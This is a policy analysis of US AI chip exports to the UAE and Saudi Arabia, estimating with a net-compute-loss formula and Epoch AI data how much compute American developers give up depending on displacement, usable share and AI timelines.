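# Exporting AI Chips to Partner Countries When Powerful AI May Be Near: How to Estimate the Opportunity Cost

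## The question, the deals and the terms needed to judge them

AI chips are processors built for the calculations that modern AI requires. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the best ones, and the US government decides which countries may buy them. Since May 2025 it has agreed to allow very large exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, two Gulf monarchies with money, energy and plans to become AI powers. The agreements tie both states to American technology and bring investment into the United States. But they also send abroad computing power that American AI developers might have used. How much that matters depends heavily on how soon very capable AI arrives and how fast it improves afterward.

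### What the chips do and what an export gives up

Developers use AI chips for training, research experiments and inference. In training, thousands of linked chips process enormous amounts of data over weeks or months to adjust the billions of numbers, called weights, that make up a model. Research experiments are mostly smaller runs that test an idea before a developer commits to a full training run. Inference means running the finished model, either to answer customers or to operate an AI agent during a long task. The same chip can usually do all three kinds of work.

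"Compute" means processing capacity, and "frontier compute" means the newest chips in clusters large enough to develop or run the most capable AI models. Because chips differ in performance, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips (introduced in 2022) that would do the same work.

A trained model is a file, so a company can run copies of it in Texas and Abu Dhabi at once, but a chip can be in only one place, and the time it spends on one job is unavailable for others. Remote access makes location matter a little less, because an engineer in California can log in to a machine in the Gulf. But chips in a training run exchange data constantly, so it is hard for a block of them in Abu Dhabi to join a cluster in Texas. Whoever controls the building, the power line and the local courts can also cut off remote users.

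Opportunity cost is the value of the best use that a decision gives up. Suppose a chip sold to Abu Dhabi would otherwise have sat in a warehouse because no American data center had the electricity to run it. By exporting it, the United States gives up almost no compute. If the chip would have gone to a California developer short of capacity, the opportunity cost is the value of whatever that developer would have done with it. The sale price doesn't reflect this difference, since Nvidia earns roughly the same from either buyer.

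This also weakens the case for exports. If American buyers would have taken every chip, selling some to the Gulf adds nothing to Nvidia's revenue, because Nvidia would have sold those chips anyway. Exports add revenue only when the chips had no American buyer, and those are the chips whose export hurts American developers least.

### From the diffusion rule to the Gulf agreements

In January 2025, in its final days, the Biden administration issued a regulation on "AI diffusion" that would have rationed American AI chips country by country. The law firm Perkins Coie lists the regulation's three tiers in *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Tier 1 included the United States and eighteen other countries, among them Japan and the United Kingdom. Tier 3 included Macau and the countries under US arms embargo, such as China and Russia. All other countries, including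 the UAE and Saudi Arabia, were in Tier 2 by default.

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the limits. Tier 1 countries could buy freely. In Tier 2, which covered all other countries except those under embargo, orders of up to about 1,700 advanced chips needed no license, and larger orders counted toward a national cap of 50,000. A government could double that cap by signing a security agreement with the United States. A company based in a Tier 2 country could apply for verified status and buy up to 320,000 chips over two years. Trusted companies from the United States and its close allies could place up to 7% of their worldwide AI capacity in a country outside Tier 1, a ceiling meant to keep "frontier training at home". According to *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*,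 from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), these company allowances came on top of the national cap, so a Tier 2 country could host more than 50,000 chips even without a security agreement.

The main events since then:

- May 13, 2025: Two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration withdrew the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The announcement, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), left formal repeal for later.
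- May 2025: On a Gulf tour that same week, President Trump concluded AI agreements with Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Emirati one provides for a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a first phase of 1 gigawatt, according to the Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.
- November 19, 2025: The Commerce Department approved chip sales to G42 and Humain, the state-backed AI companies of the UAE and Saudi Arabia. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allows each up to the equivalent of 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on security and reporting conditions. The date comes from Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*.
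- July 10, 2026: The United States eased its export rules for the UAE, letting the Emirati government and approved companies receive AI chips without a license, as BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) records.
- November 19, 2026: A new rule took effect against diversion, which means exported chips, or remote access to them, reaching a country or company barred from having them. It requires licenses for data centers that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China and other embargoed countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also extends license requirements to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the Commerce Secretary judged to carry a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion, as Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale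 of AI chips abroad*, reported.

Between the first and last of these dates, the diffusion rule remained on the books but was not fully enforced. The law firm Pillsbury described companies making "risk-based decisions" about compliance. In July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) still recorded a worldwide license requirement for advanced chips, which BIS was enforcing only for certain groups of countries and for companies based in embargoed countries. The November 2026 rule formally repealed the diffusion rule, according to *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026).

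The United States has a mutual defense treaty with Japan and is bound to the United Kingdom through NATO, but it has no such treaty with either Gulf state. The UAE has been a "Major Defense Partner" since September 2024, a status that brings military cooperation and defense trade without a treaty obligation to fight for each other. Having a defense treaty is not the same as being trusted with chips, however. The diffusion rule put Ireland and Taiwan, which have no defense treaty with the United States, in Tier 1, and Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, in Tier 2.

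### Control, diffusion and leverage

Sam Winter-Levy described the disagreement behind these reversals in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment in December 2024, a month before the diffusion rule came out. The paper draws on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials, including some in Abu Dhabi, Riyadh and Bangalore. Winter-Levy describes three strategies but acknowledges that the groupings are crude and that people mix them in practice.

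Supporters of control want to keep the most advanced chips, large clusters and model weights within a small group of close allies that would exclude the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Support is strongest among national security officials and analysts who expect AI to become dramatically more powerful soon. The best-known statement of the position is a June 2024 memo by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Supporters argue that if AI can soon design weapons and speed up science, data centers are strategic assets. A host government could steal the models inside them or seize the buildings when they matter most, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. They also argue that every additional country with frontier compute adds an entrant to a race in which developers are already tempted to cut corners on safety testing. The strategy depends on the United States and its allies remaining the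 only large suppliers, and even its supporters can't promise that they will.

Diffusion is the opposite policy of selling widely and quickly. Its supporters are mainly American technology companies and investors, along with analysts who expect powerful AI to emerge later and more gradually. They argue that a country refused American chips will turn to China, and that switching suppliers will be expensive once it has built its systems on one supplier's cloud. China may be able to win these customers through inference, which sometimes needs fewer cutting-edge chips than frontier training does. Supporters also note that American controls on commercial satellites may have helped foreign rivals grow, and that Britain's export ban on textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution mostly shrank the market for British firms. It is unclear how well these cases apply to AI chips. In 2025, Malaysia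 announced the first deployment of Huawei AI chips outside China, which involved only 3,000 chips, according to Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump’s AI Deals in the Gulf*.

The third strategy, leverage, is to sell chips in return for concessions. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would ask for AI security measures, such as protection of model weights and checks on who rents large amounts of compute. More traditional foreign policy thinkers would trade chips for wider concessions, such as military basing rights or distance from Huawei. The Carnegie Endowment paper points out that a seller who misjudges what the chips are worth either gives away a strategic technology for little or loses the deal to China. Opportunity cost sets the least the United States should accept in return, because a concession worth less than what the chips would have done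 at home leaves it worse off.

### Timelines and takeoff

Winter-Levy found that expected timelines often divide the first two camps. Supporters of control tend to expect breakthroughs soon, and think they could come abruptly and put whoever makes them first ahead of everyone else in power. Supporters of diffusion sometimes expect AI to spread through economies and armies over decades, more like electricity than the atomic bomb. They cite the scholars Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who argue that general-purpose technologies have shifted the balance of power late and indirectly, through productivity. This pattern comes from interviews with a small policy community, and it has exceptions. For example, someone who expects powerful AI within three years could still favor exports because they think American power grids can't run the chips anyway.

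The claim that powerful AI will arrive soon is also separate from the claim that it will arrive abruptly, and either could be true without the other. People with short timelines expect AI able to do most expert work, including AI research, within a few years, while people with long timelines expect it later. Takeoff refers to how fast AI's capabilities and effects grow around that point. In a fast takeoff, AI speeds up its own development and its capabilities rise sharply within months, or a year or two. In a slow takeoff, the effects build up over many years as economies and armed forces adopt the technology.

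The mixed cases show why this matters for exports. Suppose AI that can do expert work arrives in 2028, but hospitals, factories and armies need fifteen years to reorganize around it, so timelines are short and takeoff is slow. American developers would lose part of their lead if they missed some compute in 2028, but a large share of the eventual gains would depend on who had built up customers and partners. Now suppose timelines are long and takeoff is fast, with progress stalling until 2045 and then accelerating dramatically within a year. The chips shipped in 2026 would be scrap by then, and their loss would hardly matter. The things that had grown up around them might still matter, such as power plants, data center sites and a Gulf AI industry with twenty years of experience. The loss of chips exported today matters most if timelines are short and takeoff is fast.

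### The formula for net compute loss

One expression gives the size of that loss:

s = E × d × (1 − a) / W

Here, s is the net compute loss as a share of the compute American developers would otherwise have. Stargate UAE, which leads the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus, illustrates the terms. It is a venture of G42 with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank.

E is the exported compute. For Stargate UAE, that means asking how many H100-equivalents a gigawatt of power can run.

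W is the amount of compute American developers would have had if the export had never happened. It has to be in the same units as E and refer to the same date. American capacity is growing quickly, so a loss measured against last year's total will look too big.

The displacement rate, d, is the share of the exported compute that American developers would otherwise have used. Much of the public argument over the Gulf agreements is about this number. Critics say the projects will reduce data center construction in the United States, which implies a high d, while supporters say they bring in additional capital for AI infrastructure, which implies a low one.

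The usable share, a, is the fraction of the exported compute that American developers could still use in a crisis. There is reason to set it above zero, since OpenAI is part of Stargate UAE, but below one, given the control camp's worry about seizure.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let E be 1 million H100-equivalents and W 20 million. If half of the exported chips would otherwise have worked for American developers, and 60% stay usable in a crisis, then s is 1 million × 0.5 × 0.4 / 20 million, or 1%. If the host cuts off all access, s rises to 2.5%. If, in addition, every chip would otherwise have gone to an American developer, s reaches 5%. If no American developer would have had the chips, s is zero whatever the host does. The opportunity cost also depends on what the missing chips would have been doing, so a 1% loss of compute might mean a few days' delay or might hardly register.

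The formula should be run separately for each group of owners and the results added up, because averages across groups can mislead. According to Just Security, G42 will reportedly receive a fifth of the chips the UAE may buy, and American companies will operate the rest. Suppose that 100 chips are split that way, that the 80 run by American companies would all have worked for American developers at home and all remain usable in a crisis, and that G42's 20 would never have gone to an American developer and are out of reach. Nothing is lost in this case, but the average d and the average a are both 0.8, so the formula gives a loss of 16 chips. If instead only G42's 20 chips would have gone to American developers, all 20 are lost, but the averages give a loss of 4.

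## Counting the compute in a deal

The formula for net compute loss starts from E, the exported compute, and W, the compute American developers would otherwise have. No press release gives either one directly, and news coverage of the Gulf agreements often mixes up four different figures for E:

- Announced compute is what governments and companies say they plan to buy or build, often over many years.
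- Licensed compute is what the Commerce Department has given permission to export.
- Shipped compute is what suppliers have delivered.
- Running compute is installed, powered and available for work.

Only running chips can train models or serve customers, so E should be the compute running on a given date. The other three figures help predict E.

### Converting chips and megawatts

The most detailed public estimates come from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts a chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed in 8-bit operations, a low-precision arithmetic now common in AI, by the speed of an H100. In Epoch AI's sales tables, Nvidia's B200 and its successor, the B300, both come out at 2.53 H100-equivalents. The GB300 chips approved for the Gulf are B300s paired with a general-purpose Nvidia processor, so the same factor applies. (Nvidia also uses the name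 GB300 for a module carrying two B300s. If the Commerce Department meant modules, the licensed amounts below would double.)

H100-equivalents are an imperfect guide to real performance, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its compute measured in 8-bit operations had grown only 2.6-fold. Newer chips are evidently better at running agents than their H100-equivalent ratings indicate. An exported cluster consists of new chips, while the American stock includes many old ones, so this method probably understates how much agent work the United States gives up by exporting.

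Converting from electricity is harder, because a power figure can refer to the chips alone, to all the IT equipment, or to the whole facility. For the first stage of Stargate UAE, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* gives 253,000 H100-equivalents at 200 megawatts (MW). At 2.53 H100-equivalents per GB300, that is 100,000 GB300s, or 2 kilowatts per chip. The 200 MW is IT power, which covers the chips, servers and networking. The chips alone are rated at 1.4 kilowatts each, or 140 MW in total. Cooling and other overhead add 20–50% to IT power, according to Epoch AI, so the whole facility would need 240–300 MW.

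### The United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, news organizations reported that the UAE would be able to import 500,000 of Nvidia's top chips a year. American companies would get 80% and G42 the other 20%. This split affects who could use the chips in a crisis. If all the chips were GB300s, at 2.53 H100-equivalents each, the quota would equal about 1.27 million H100-equivalents a year, including 253,000 for G42.

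The other headline number is the campus's capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). Lennart Heim calculated that the campus could support up to 2.5 million B200s, as Combs reported in *UAE chip deal*. At 2.53 H100-equivalents per B200, that is 6.3 million H100-equivalents. Filling the campus would take five years of the full quota, assuming every chip went there. At full capacity, the campus could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

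Emirati officials began reworking the project's design after Iranian missile and drone attacks on the Gulf in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Four people familiar with the project told Reuters that it would now probably be a network of data centers spread around the country. The first phase, the 1 GW Stargate UAE cluster, is expected to go ahead on its original site with added protection. G42 said that work was progressing as planned.

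The licensed amount is much smaller. The November 2025 approval allowed G42 up to 35,000 GB300s, or about 88,500 H100-equivalents (35,000 × 2.53). At 2 kilowatts per chip, they would use 70 MW, about a third of the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE. The July 2026 rule change lets approved buyers import more chips without a new license, so the licensed amount is no longer a useful upper limit.

Shipments are the hardest figure for outsiders to determine. The chip import database in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate where chips are. That is the right kind of evidence, but no firm public count exists of the chips delivered for Stargate UAE. Even a good count would overstate the compute in use, because installing delivered chips can take weeks or months.

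Epoch AI still listed no running compute at Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, on November 18, 2026. It projected that the first two buildings would be operating by December 1, with 200 MW and 253,000 H100-equivalents. It is unclear whether they met that date. The projection relies on a satellite image from November 2025, which showed both buildings partly finished. Epoch AI compared them with a similar data center in the emirate of Ajman, which was more than a year behind schedule and due in December 2026. The Stargate buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman site but were going up faster, so Epoch AI expected both sites to finish at about the same time. In September, The Straits Times also reported that the first 200 MW was due in 2026. Until someone confirms that the buildings are operating, an estimate should count their running compute as zero and list the 253,000 H100-equivalents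 as a forecast.

Epoch AI's median date for the full 1 GW is January 2028, when it expects about 2.02 million H100-equivalents. This assumes that eight more 100 MW buildings go up on staggered schedules, each taking about a year and a half, and that they hold better chips. The first 200 MW supplies about 1.27 H100-equivalents per kilowatt, and the remaining 800 MW would have to supply about 2.2. With GB300s throughout, 1 GW would hold only 500,000 chips at 2.53 H100-equivalents each, or 1.27 million H100-equivalents. The November 2025 image showed no clear sign of work on the other eight buildings, and the war started three months later, so the full 1 GW seems likely to arrive after January 2028.

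### Saudi Arabia

The Saudi plans are less tied to a single site. On November 19, 2025, Humain said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips (Hancock 2026, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*). If all of them were GB300s, each equivalent to 2.53 H100s, that would be about 1.52 million H100-equivalents. During the same visit to Washington, Elon Musk announced a 500 MW data center in partnership with Humain for the AI developer xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 500 MW would run 250,000 GB300s, or about 630,000 H100-equivalents. The xAI center will also use Nvidia chips, so adding the two figures could count some of the same chips twice.

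Hours after Humain's announcement, the Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 GB300s for the company, or about 88,500 H100-equivalents. Those 35,000 chips were about 6% of the 600,000 Humain wanted.

A plan from October 2026 is smaller but has a schedule. Humain and Nvidia intend to deploy about 27,000 GPUs (the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI) and up to 84 MW of capacity. The program starts in the fourth quarter of 2026, and Hancock reports large-scale deployments should follow from mid-2027. An unnamed American customer is to get 50 MW of the capacity, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

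This plan's chip count and power capacity give very different estimates of its compute. If the 27,000 GPUs are B300s, they equal about 68,000 H100-equivalents. At the 2.2 H100-equivalents per kilowatt that Epoch AI's forecast implies for the later Stargate UAE buildings, 84 MW would support about 185,000 H100-equivalents. The plan's 84 MW works out to 3.1 kilowatts per GPU, about 50% more than a GB300 needs. Cooling could explain some of the difference, or the chips could be from a newer generation that uses more power. The range is hard to narrow without knowing the chip model.

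Humain plans to build far more in the long term. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah reported in *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) that the company plans more than 6 GW in Saudi Arabia and says it is on schedule despite the war. With GB300s, that would be about 7.6 million H100-equivalents. Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion from investors for data centers. At the $38 million per megawatt that Epoch AI estimates for Stargate UAE, $2.5 billion would pay for about 66 MW, and 6 GW would cost some $230 billion. Humain has other backers, including Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, but the 6 GW figure is best read as an aspiration.

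| | UAE | Saudi Arabia |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 500,000 chips a year (May 2025): 1.27 million H100-equivalents a year; 5 GW campus (May 2025): 6.3 million | 600,000 chips (November 2025): 1.52 million; 500 MW for xAI (November 2025): 630,000; 84 MW (October 2026): 68,000–185,000 |
| Licensed | 35,000 GB300s for G42 (November 2025): 88,500; no license needed for approved buyers since July 2026 | 35,000 GB300s for Humain (November 2025): 88,500 |
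| Shipped | No firm public count | No firm public count |
| Running | Stargate UAE: zero on November 18, 2026; 253,000 forecast for December 2026 | No Saudi site in Epoch AI's June 2026 list of large data centers, which covers only a minority of the world's compute |

### How much compute American companies have

The most recent published totals of AI compute are too old to use for W directly, so a total for late 2026 has to be extrapolated. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI chips sold up to then at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Josh You's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, from May 2026, gave a figure of about 20 million, which fits the stock at the end of 2025.

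Chip by chip and quarter by quarter, Epoch AI's sales tables add up to 12.6 million H100-equivalents by mid-2025. The 2.6-fold growth over the following year brings the total to about 33 million in mid-2026. For later dates, the best guide is Epoch AI's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026), which found that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If sales keep growing at that rate, the total stock will grow at about the same rate:

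- End of 2026: 33 million × √2.5 = 52 million
- January 2028: 52 million × 2.5 = 130 million

American companies own most of this compute. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The American share is higher, because the 71% leaves out SpaceX and specialist cloud companies such as CoreWeave. With 71% as a floor, W is about 37 million at the end of 2026 and 92 million in January 2028.

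There is a case for a smaller W, because Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose advertisements and recommend videos, and cloud companies rent chips to many kinds of customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what five leading American developers were using in December 2025: 1.74 million H100-equivalents at OpenAI, 1.58 million at Google DeepMind, 1.19 million at Anthropic, 1.0 million at Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million at SpaceX's AI division. The total, 6.1 million, was about 30% of the world's stock. If that share holds, the five will have about 16 million at the end of 2026 and 39 million in January 2028. They will probably have more, since OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry overall.

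| | End of 2026 | January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| World compute (H100-equivalents) | 52 million | 130 million |
| Owned by the five largest American owners | 37 million | 92 million |
| Used by the five leading developers | 16 million | 39 million |
| Stargate UAE, as forecast | 253,000 | 2.02 million |
| Stargate UAE as a share of American-owned compute | 0.7% | 2.2% |
| Stargate UAE as a share of the five developers' compute | 1.6% | 5.2% |

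The broad W is better for estimating how much compute the United States could use in an emergency, because cloud companies could move chips from other customers to AI developers. The narrow W is better for estimating how much compute developers would go without in ordinary times. With either W, the percentages are upper limits on Stargate UAE's opportunity cost, because they assume a displacement rate of 1 and a usable share of zero.

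The 2028 figures could easily be off by a third. If the world's stock grew only twofold between the end of 2026 and January 2028, Stargate UAE would be 2.7% of American-owned compute, and with threefold growth it would be 1.8%. Epoch AI also counts chips when suppliers deliver them, so part of W won't be running yet. If installation takes three months on average, the running stock is about a fifth smaller and the 2.2% becomes 2.8%. But if Stargate UAE's 2.02 million H100-equivalents arrived a year late, in January 2029, and American compute kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would make up only 0.9% of it.

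A high estimate for both countries assumes that the UAE takes its full quota in 2026 and 2027, Humain gets all 600,000 of its chips, and all of these chips are GB300s running by January 2028. That would be 1.6 million chips × 2.53, or about 4 million H100-equivalents, equal to 4.4% of American-owned compute. Newer chips would raise the figure. But nothing was confirmed as running at Stargate UAE in November 2026, so the Gulf would have to build extremely quickly to reach this total.

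Epoch AI assigns chips to their owners wherever the chips are, according to its *AI Chip Owners*. W therefore already includes any chips that American companies own in the Gulf. These are too few to change W much, but adding them to W would count them twice.

### Common mistakes

Ranking projects by gigawatts is unreliable even when all the figures refer to IT power. Amazon's data center in New Carlisle, Indiana, has 1,037 MW, while the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 MW. Yet Epoch AI estimates that Abilene has more compute, with 1.02 million H100-equivalents against New Carlisle's 818,000. The two sites use different chips, and New Carlisle's provide less compute per megawatt.

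Chip counts mislead for a similar reason. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of the AI chips it makes with Google rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, but the compute in those shipments doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents because the newer chips were more powerful, according to Epoch AI. If the UAE's quota stays at 500,000 top chips a year while the top chip improves, the exported compute will grow without a new deal.

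Mismatched dates cause the largest errors. Stargate UAE's 2.02 million H100-equivalents would be 1.6% of the world's AI compute expected in January 2028, but dividing them by the older total of 20 million in You's essay gives 10%. Comparing a yearly quota with everything ever sold, rather than with yearly sales, is just as misleading. About 20 million H100-equivalents were sold in the year to mid-2026, and the UAE's quota, at 500,000 GB300s, would have been about 6% of that.

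### Could the largest training site of 2029 be in the UAE?

A small share of total compute could still matter for training if it were all in one exceptionally large cluster. In 2025 an unnamed American official said the deal could put the most powerful AI training site of 2029 in the UAE.

The first phase won't achieve that. The first 200 MW would have 253,000 H100-equivalents, about a sixth as many as Colossus 2, the SpaceX data center in Memphis that Epoch AI ranks as the world's largest, with 1.48 million. Stargate UAE is supposed to reach 2.02 million in January 2028. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected that by then Meta's Hyperion would have 3.7 million and a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, 3.5 million. Google's Goodnight site should reach about 2 million a few months earlier. Stargate UAE would then be roughly level with the third-largest American site, and there may be others that Epoch AI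 doesn't track.

The official's remark therefore depends on the rest of the 5 GW campus. The full campus would hold 6.3 million H100-equivalents if it used B200s, or about 11 million if it used the chips that Epoch AI's forecast implies for the later Stargate buildings. Since August 2024, the compute at the largest single site has doubled every seven months. If that growth continued from Colossus 2's present size, the largest site at the start of 2029 would have about 17 million H100-equivalents, well above the UAE campus.

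That trend may not last. With the same chips, a site of 17 million H100-equivalents would need nearly 8 GW, while Colossus 2 now uses about 1.2 GW. Hyperion's 3.7 million is below the roughly 5 million the trend implies for January 2028. If the record doubled only once between January 2028 and January 2029, it would be 7.4 million, and a complete 5 GW campus with the newer chips would exceed it.

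So the official's remark was not absurd at the time, but it has since become much less likely to come true. The UAE would have to go from no confirmed running compute to 5 GW in about three years, all in one place. Officials are now leaning toward spreading everything after the first gigawatt across the country, and by Epoch AI's rule of thumb, buildings more than about 10 kilometers apart don't count as one data center.

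## Working out where the chips would have gone otherwise

Counting Stargate UAE's whole share of American-owned compute (0.7% at the end of 2026 and 2.2% in January 2028) as a loss assumes a displacement rate, d, of 1. The true rate could be much lower. Nobody can observe d, because that would require knowing what would have happened without the export. But d depends mostly on whether American developers are short of chips, buildings with power, or money, and there is evidence on all three.

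### Three cases

If chip factories are sold out and can't expand, every chip that goes to Abu Dhabi is one that another buyer doesn't get. When the other buyer is American, d is close to 1.

If American sites have no spare electricity, d is close to 0, at least for a while. If new power arrives six months later, a chip kept in the US would have started running then, so d rises sharply. If power stays scarce for years, the chip may never be installed, because operators will fill each new building with the newest chips they can buy.

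Gulf investment in the US can make d negative. Suppose the UAE imports 100 chips, of which American developers would otherwise have run 30. In return, Emirati investors pay for a power plant and data center in Texas, which let American developers run 40 chips that would have sat idle. American developers gain 10 chips overall, so d is −0.1. But if chips are scarce, rather than power or data centers, the same investment would not lower d, because the Texas data center would fill up with chips that another American data center would have received. To lower d, Gulf money would then have to pay for more chip production.

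Reality is a mixture, so it helps to break d into parts:

d = (share of the chips that would have existed anyway × share of those that American developers would have got × share of those that they could have run) − compute added at home

The last term is the extra American compute that Gulf money makes possible, per unit of exported compute. The first term is below 1 if Gulf orders lead to more production. Suppose a 10% rise in chip prices would raise chip production by 2% and cut other buyers' orders by 8%. Then a fifth of any Gulf order would come from extra production and four-fifths from chips other buyers would have bought.

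Who runs the chips once they are in Abu Dhabi affects the usable share, a, but not d.

### The 2025 dispute

Within days of the Gulf agreements, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks chip factories and data centers, made the case for a low or negative d. In *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kourabi (2025) argued that the deals would increase the compute available to American companies, partly because the Gulf had cheap energy, while American grids were reaching their physical limits and Europe had been held back by power shortages and slow permits.

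The other part was that Gulf investors could supply cheap capital to both large and small cloud companies. The largest used to pay for data centers out of their own funds, but by 2025 even they were turning to investment firms such as Apollo and Blackstone. More than 150 "neoclouds", smaller companies that rent out AI chips, had weaker credit, and a single rise in interest rates could end one of their projects. Patel and colleagues also expected American companies to use most of the Emirati chips, starting with Microsoft.

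Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, took the opposite view in an essay that ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, published the same month. Mowshowitz argued that the pool of advanced American chips was "essentially fixed" and that big technology companies had the money to buy all of it indefinitely. Mowshowitz thought electricity was the one clearly valuable thing the Gulf could offer, and that America lacked it only because it had chosen not to clear the way for new power plants. Jordan Schneider, who edits ChinaTalk, likewise wrote that the deals would "cannibalize US build-out". Schneider also argued that Washington could have asked for three times the market price, because China had so few chips to sell that the Gulf's alternative was to have none.

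The dispute between the two sides is largely about facts. Mowshowitz called the question of whether American companies were short of funds a "major crux", and accepted that the deals would look much better if money or power would have run out before the chips did. Patel and colleagues' argument depended on at least one of those shortages being real. There is now a year and a half of evidence on both.

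### Is the supply of chips fixed?

An AI chip needs a logic die to do the calculations, high-bandwidth memory to feed it data, and advanced packaging to join the two. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's supply of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic dies. AI companies could have outbid phone makers for more dies, but there was hardly any packaging or memory left to bid for, so a Gulf order in 2025 could not have added many chips to the world's supply.

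Supply can grow and still be "fixed" in the sense that Gulf orders don't change it. Packaging capacity nearly doubled during 2025, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month to 65,000–75,000. But suppliers have to plan such expansions well ahead, and the American buyers already waiting gave them enough reason to expand without Gulf orders.

Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026), in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, found that by 2026 the packaging shortage was easing and the main limit had become the 3-nanometer production lines of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips. They expected AI to take just under 60% of those lines' output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. TSMC would need about two years to catch up with demand, because it has to build cleanrooms before it can install more machines.

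Most of the capacity that could still be shifted to AI is in smartphones. According to Chiam and colleagues, if TSMC moved a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers meant for phones in 2026 to AI, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's next-generation Rubin chips. At that rate, replacing the 500,000 top chips in the UAE's yearly quota would take about 18% of the phone wafers. That is physically possible, but American companies are bidding for the same wafers, so Gulf orders probably wouldn't free many that American orders wouldn't. Memory is even less flexible. A 10% fall in phone and computer sales would free ordinary memory chips equal to only about 3% of world demand, and memory makers were earning such good margins on those chips that they had little reason to switch to high-bandwidth memory.

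Chiam, Xie and Wang, who also write for SemiAnalysis, undercut the firm's 2025 argument. They found that the largest cloud companies would have spent more in 2026 if more chips had been available. When supply is short, additional Gulf capital mostly bids up the price of the same chips.

In August 2026 Nvidia told investors that customers' plans implied a doubling of its revenue in 2027, but that it expected growth of only about 70%, with memory as the biggest constraint. *What Nvidia's Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* (Martin, 2026) put the unmet demand at more than $100 billion. If Nvidia's revenue this fiscal year matches the $411 billion that analysts expect, the 30-point gap in growth would be about $123 billion. The whole first gigawatt of Stargate UAE would cost about $38 billion, buildings included, at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 million per megawatt, so the customers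 still waiting could buy its chips about three times over.

Nvidia's figure may be exaggerated, since the company benefits from talk of strong demand and customers who face waits of up to a year have a reason to order more than they need. Still, buyers for Stargate UAE's chips would be hard to find only if the gap were exaggerated several times over.

### Can American sites power more chips?

The clearest evidence of a power shortage comes from internal Amazon documents obtained by Business Insider. They show that the company was keeping racks of new GB300s in warehouses because some of its data centers had room for them but not enough electricity. The trade press called them "dark GPUs", as in TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). According to *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, Amazon expected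 about $5 billion of these racks in August and about $3 billion a month from then on. Epoch AI's cost estimate for Stargate UAE works out to about $76,000 per GB300 with the building included. At that price, $3 billion buys roughly 40,000 GB300s a month, which is more than G42's entire license of November 2025 covered.

For a chip that would have joined Amazon's queue, d is close to 0. But it is unclear how many racks are waiting or for how long, and the same documents contain evidence of a chip shortage. Amazon had changed its procedures so that it could take ownership of racks before it had anywhere to put them, apparently to keep competitors from getting them first. That only makes sense if chips are scarce, and it means another company might have plugged in the racks that Amazon stored.

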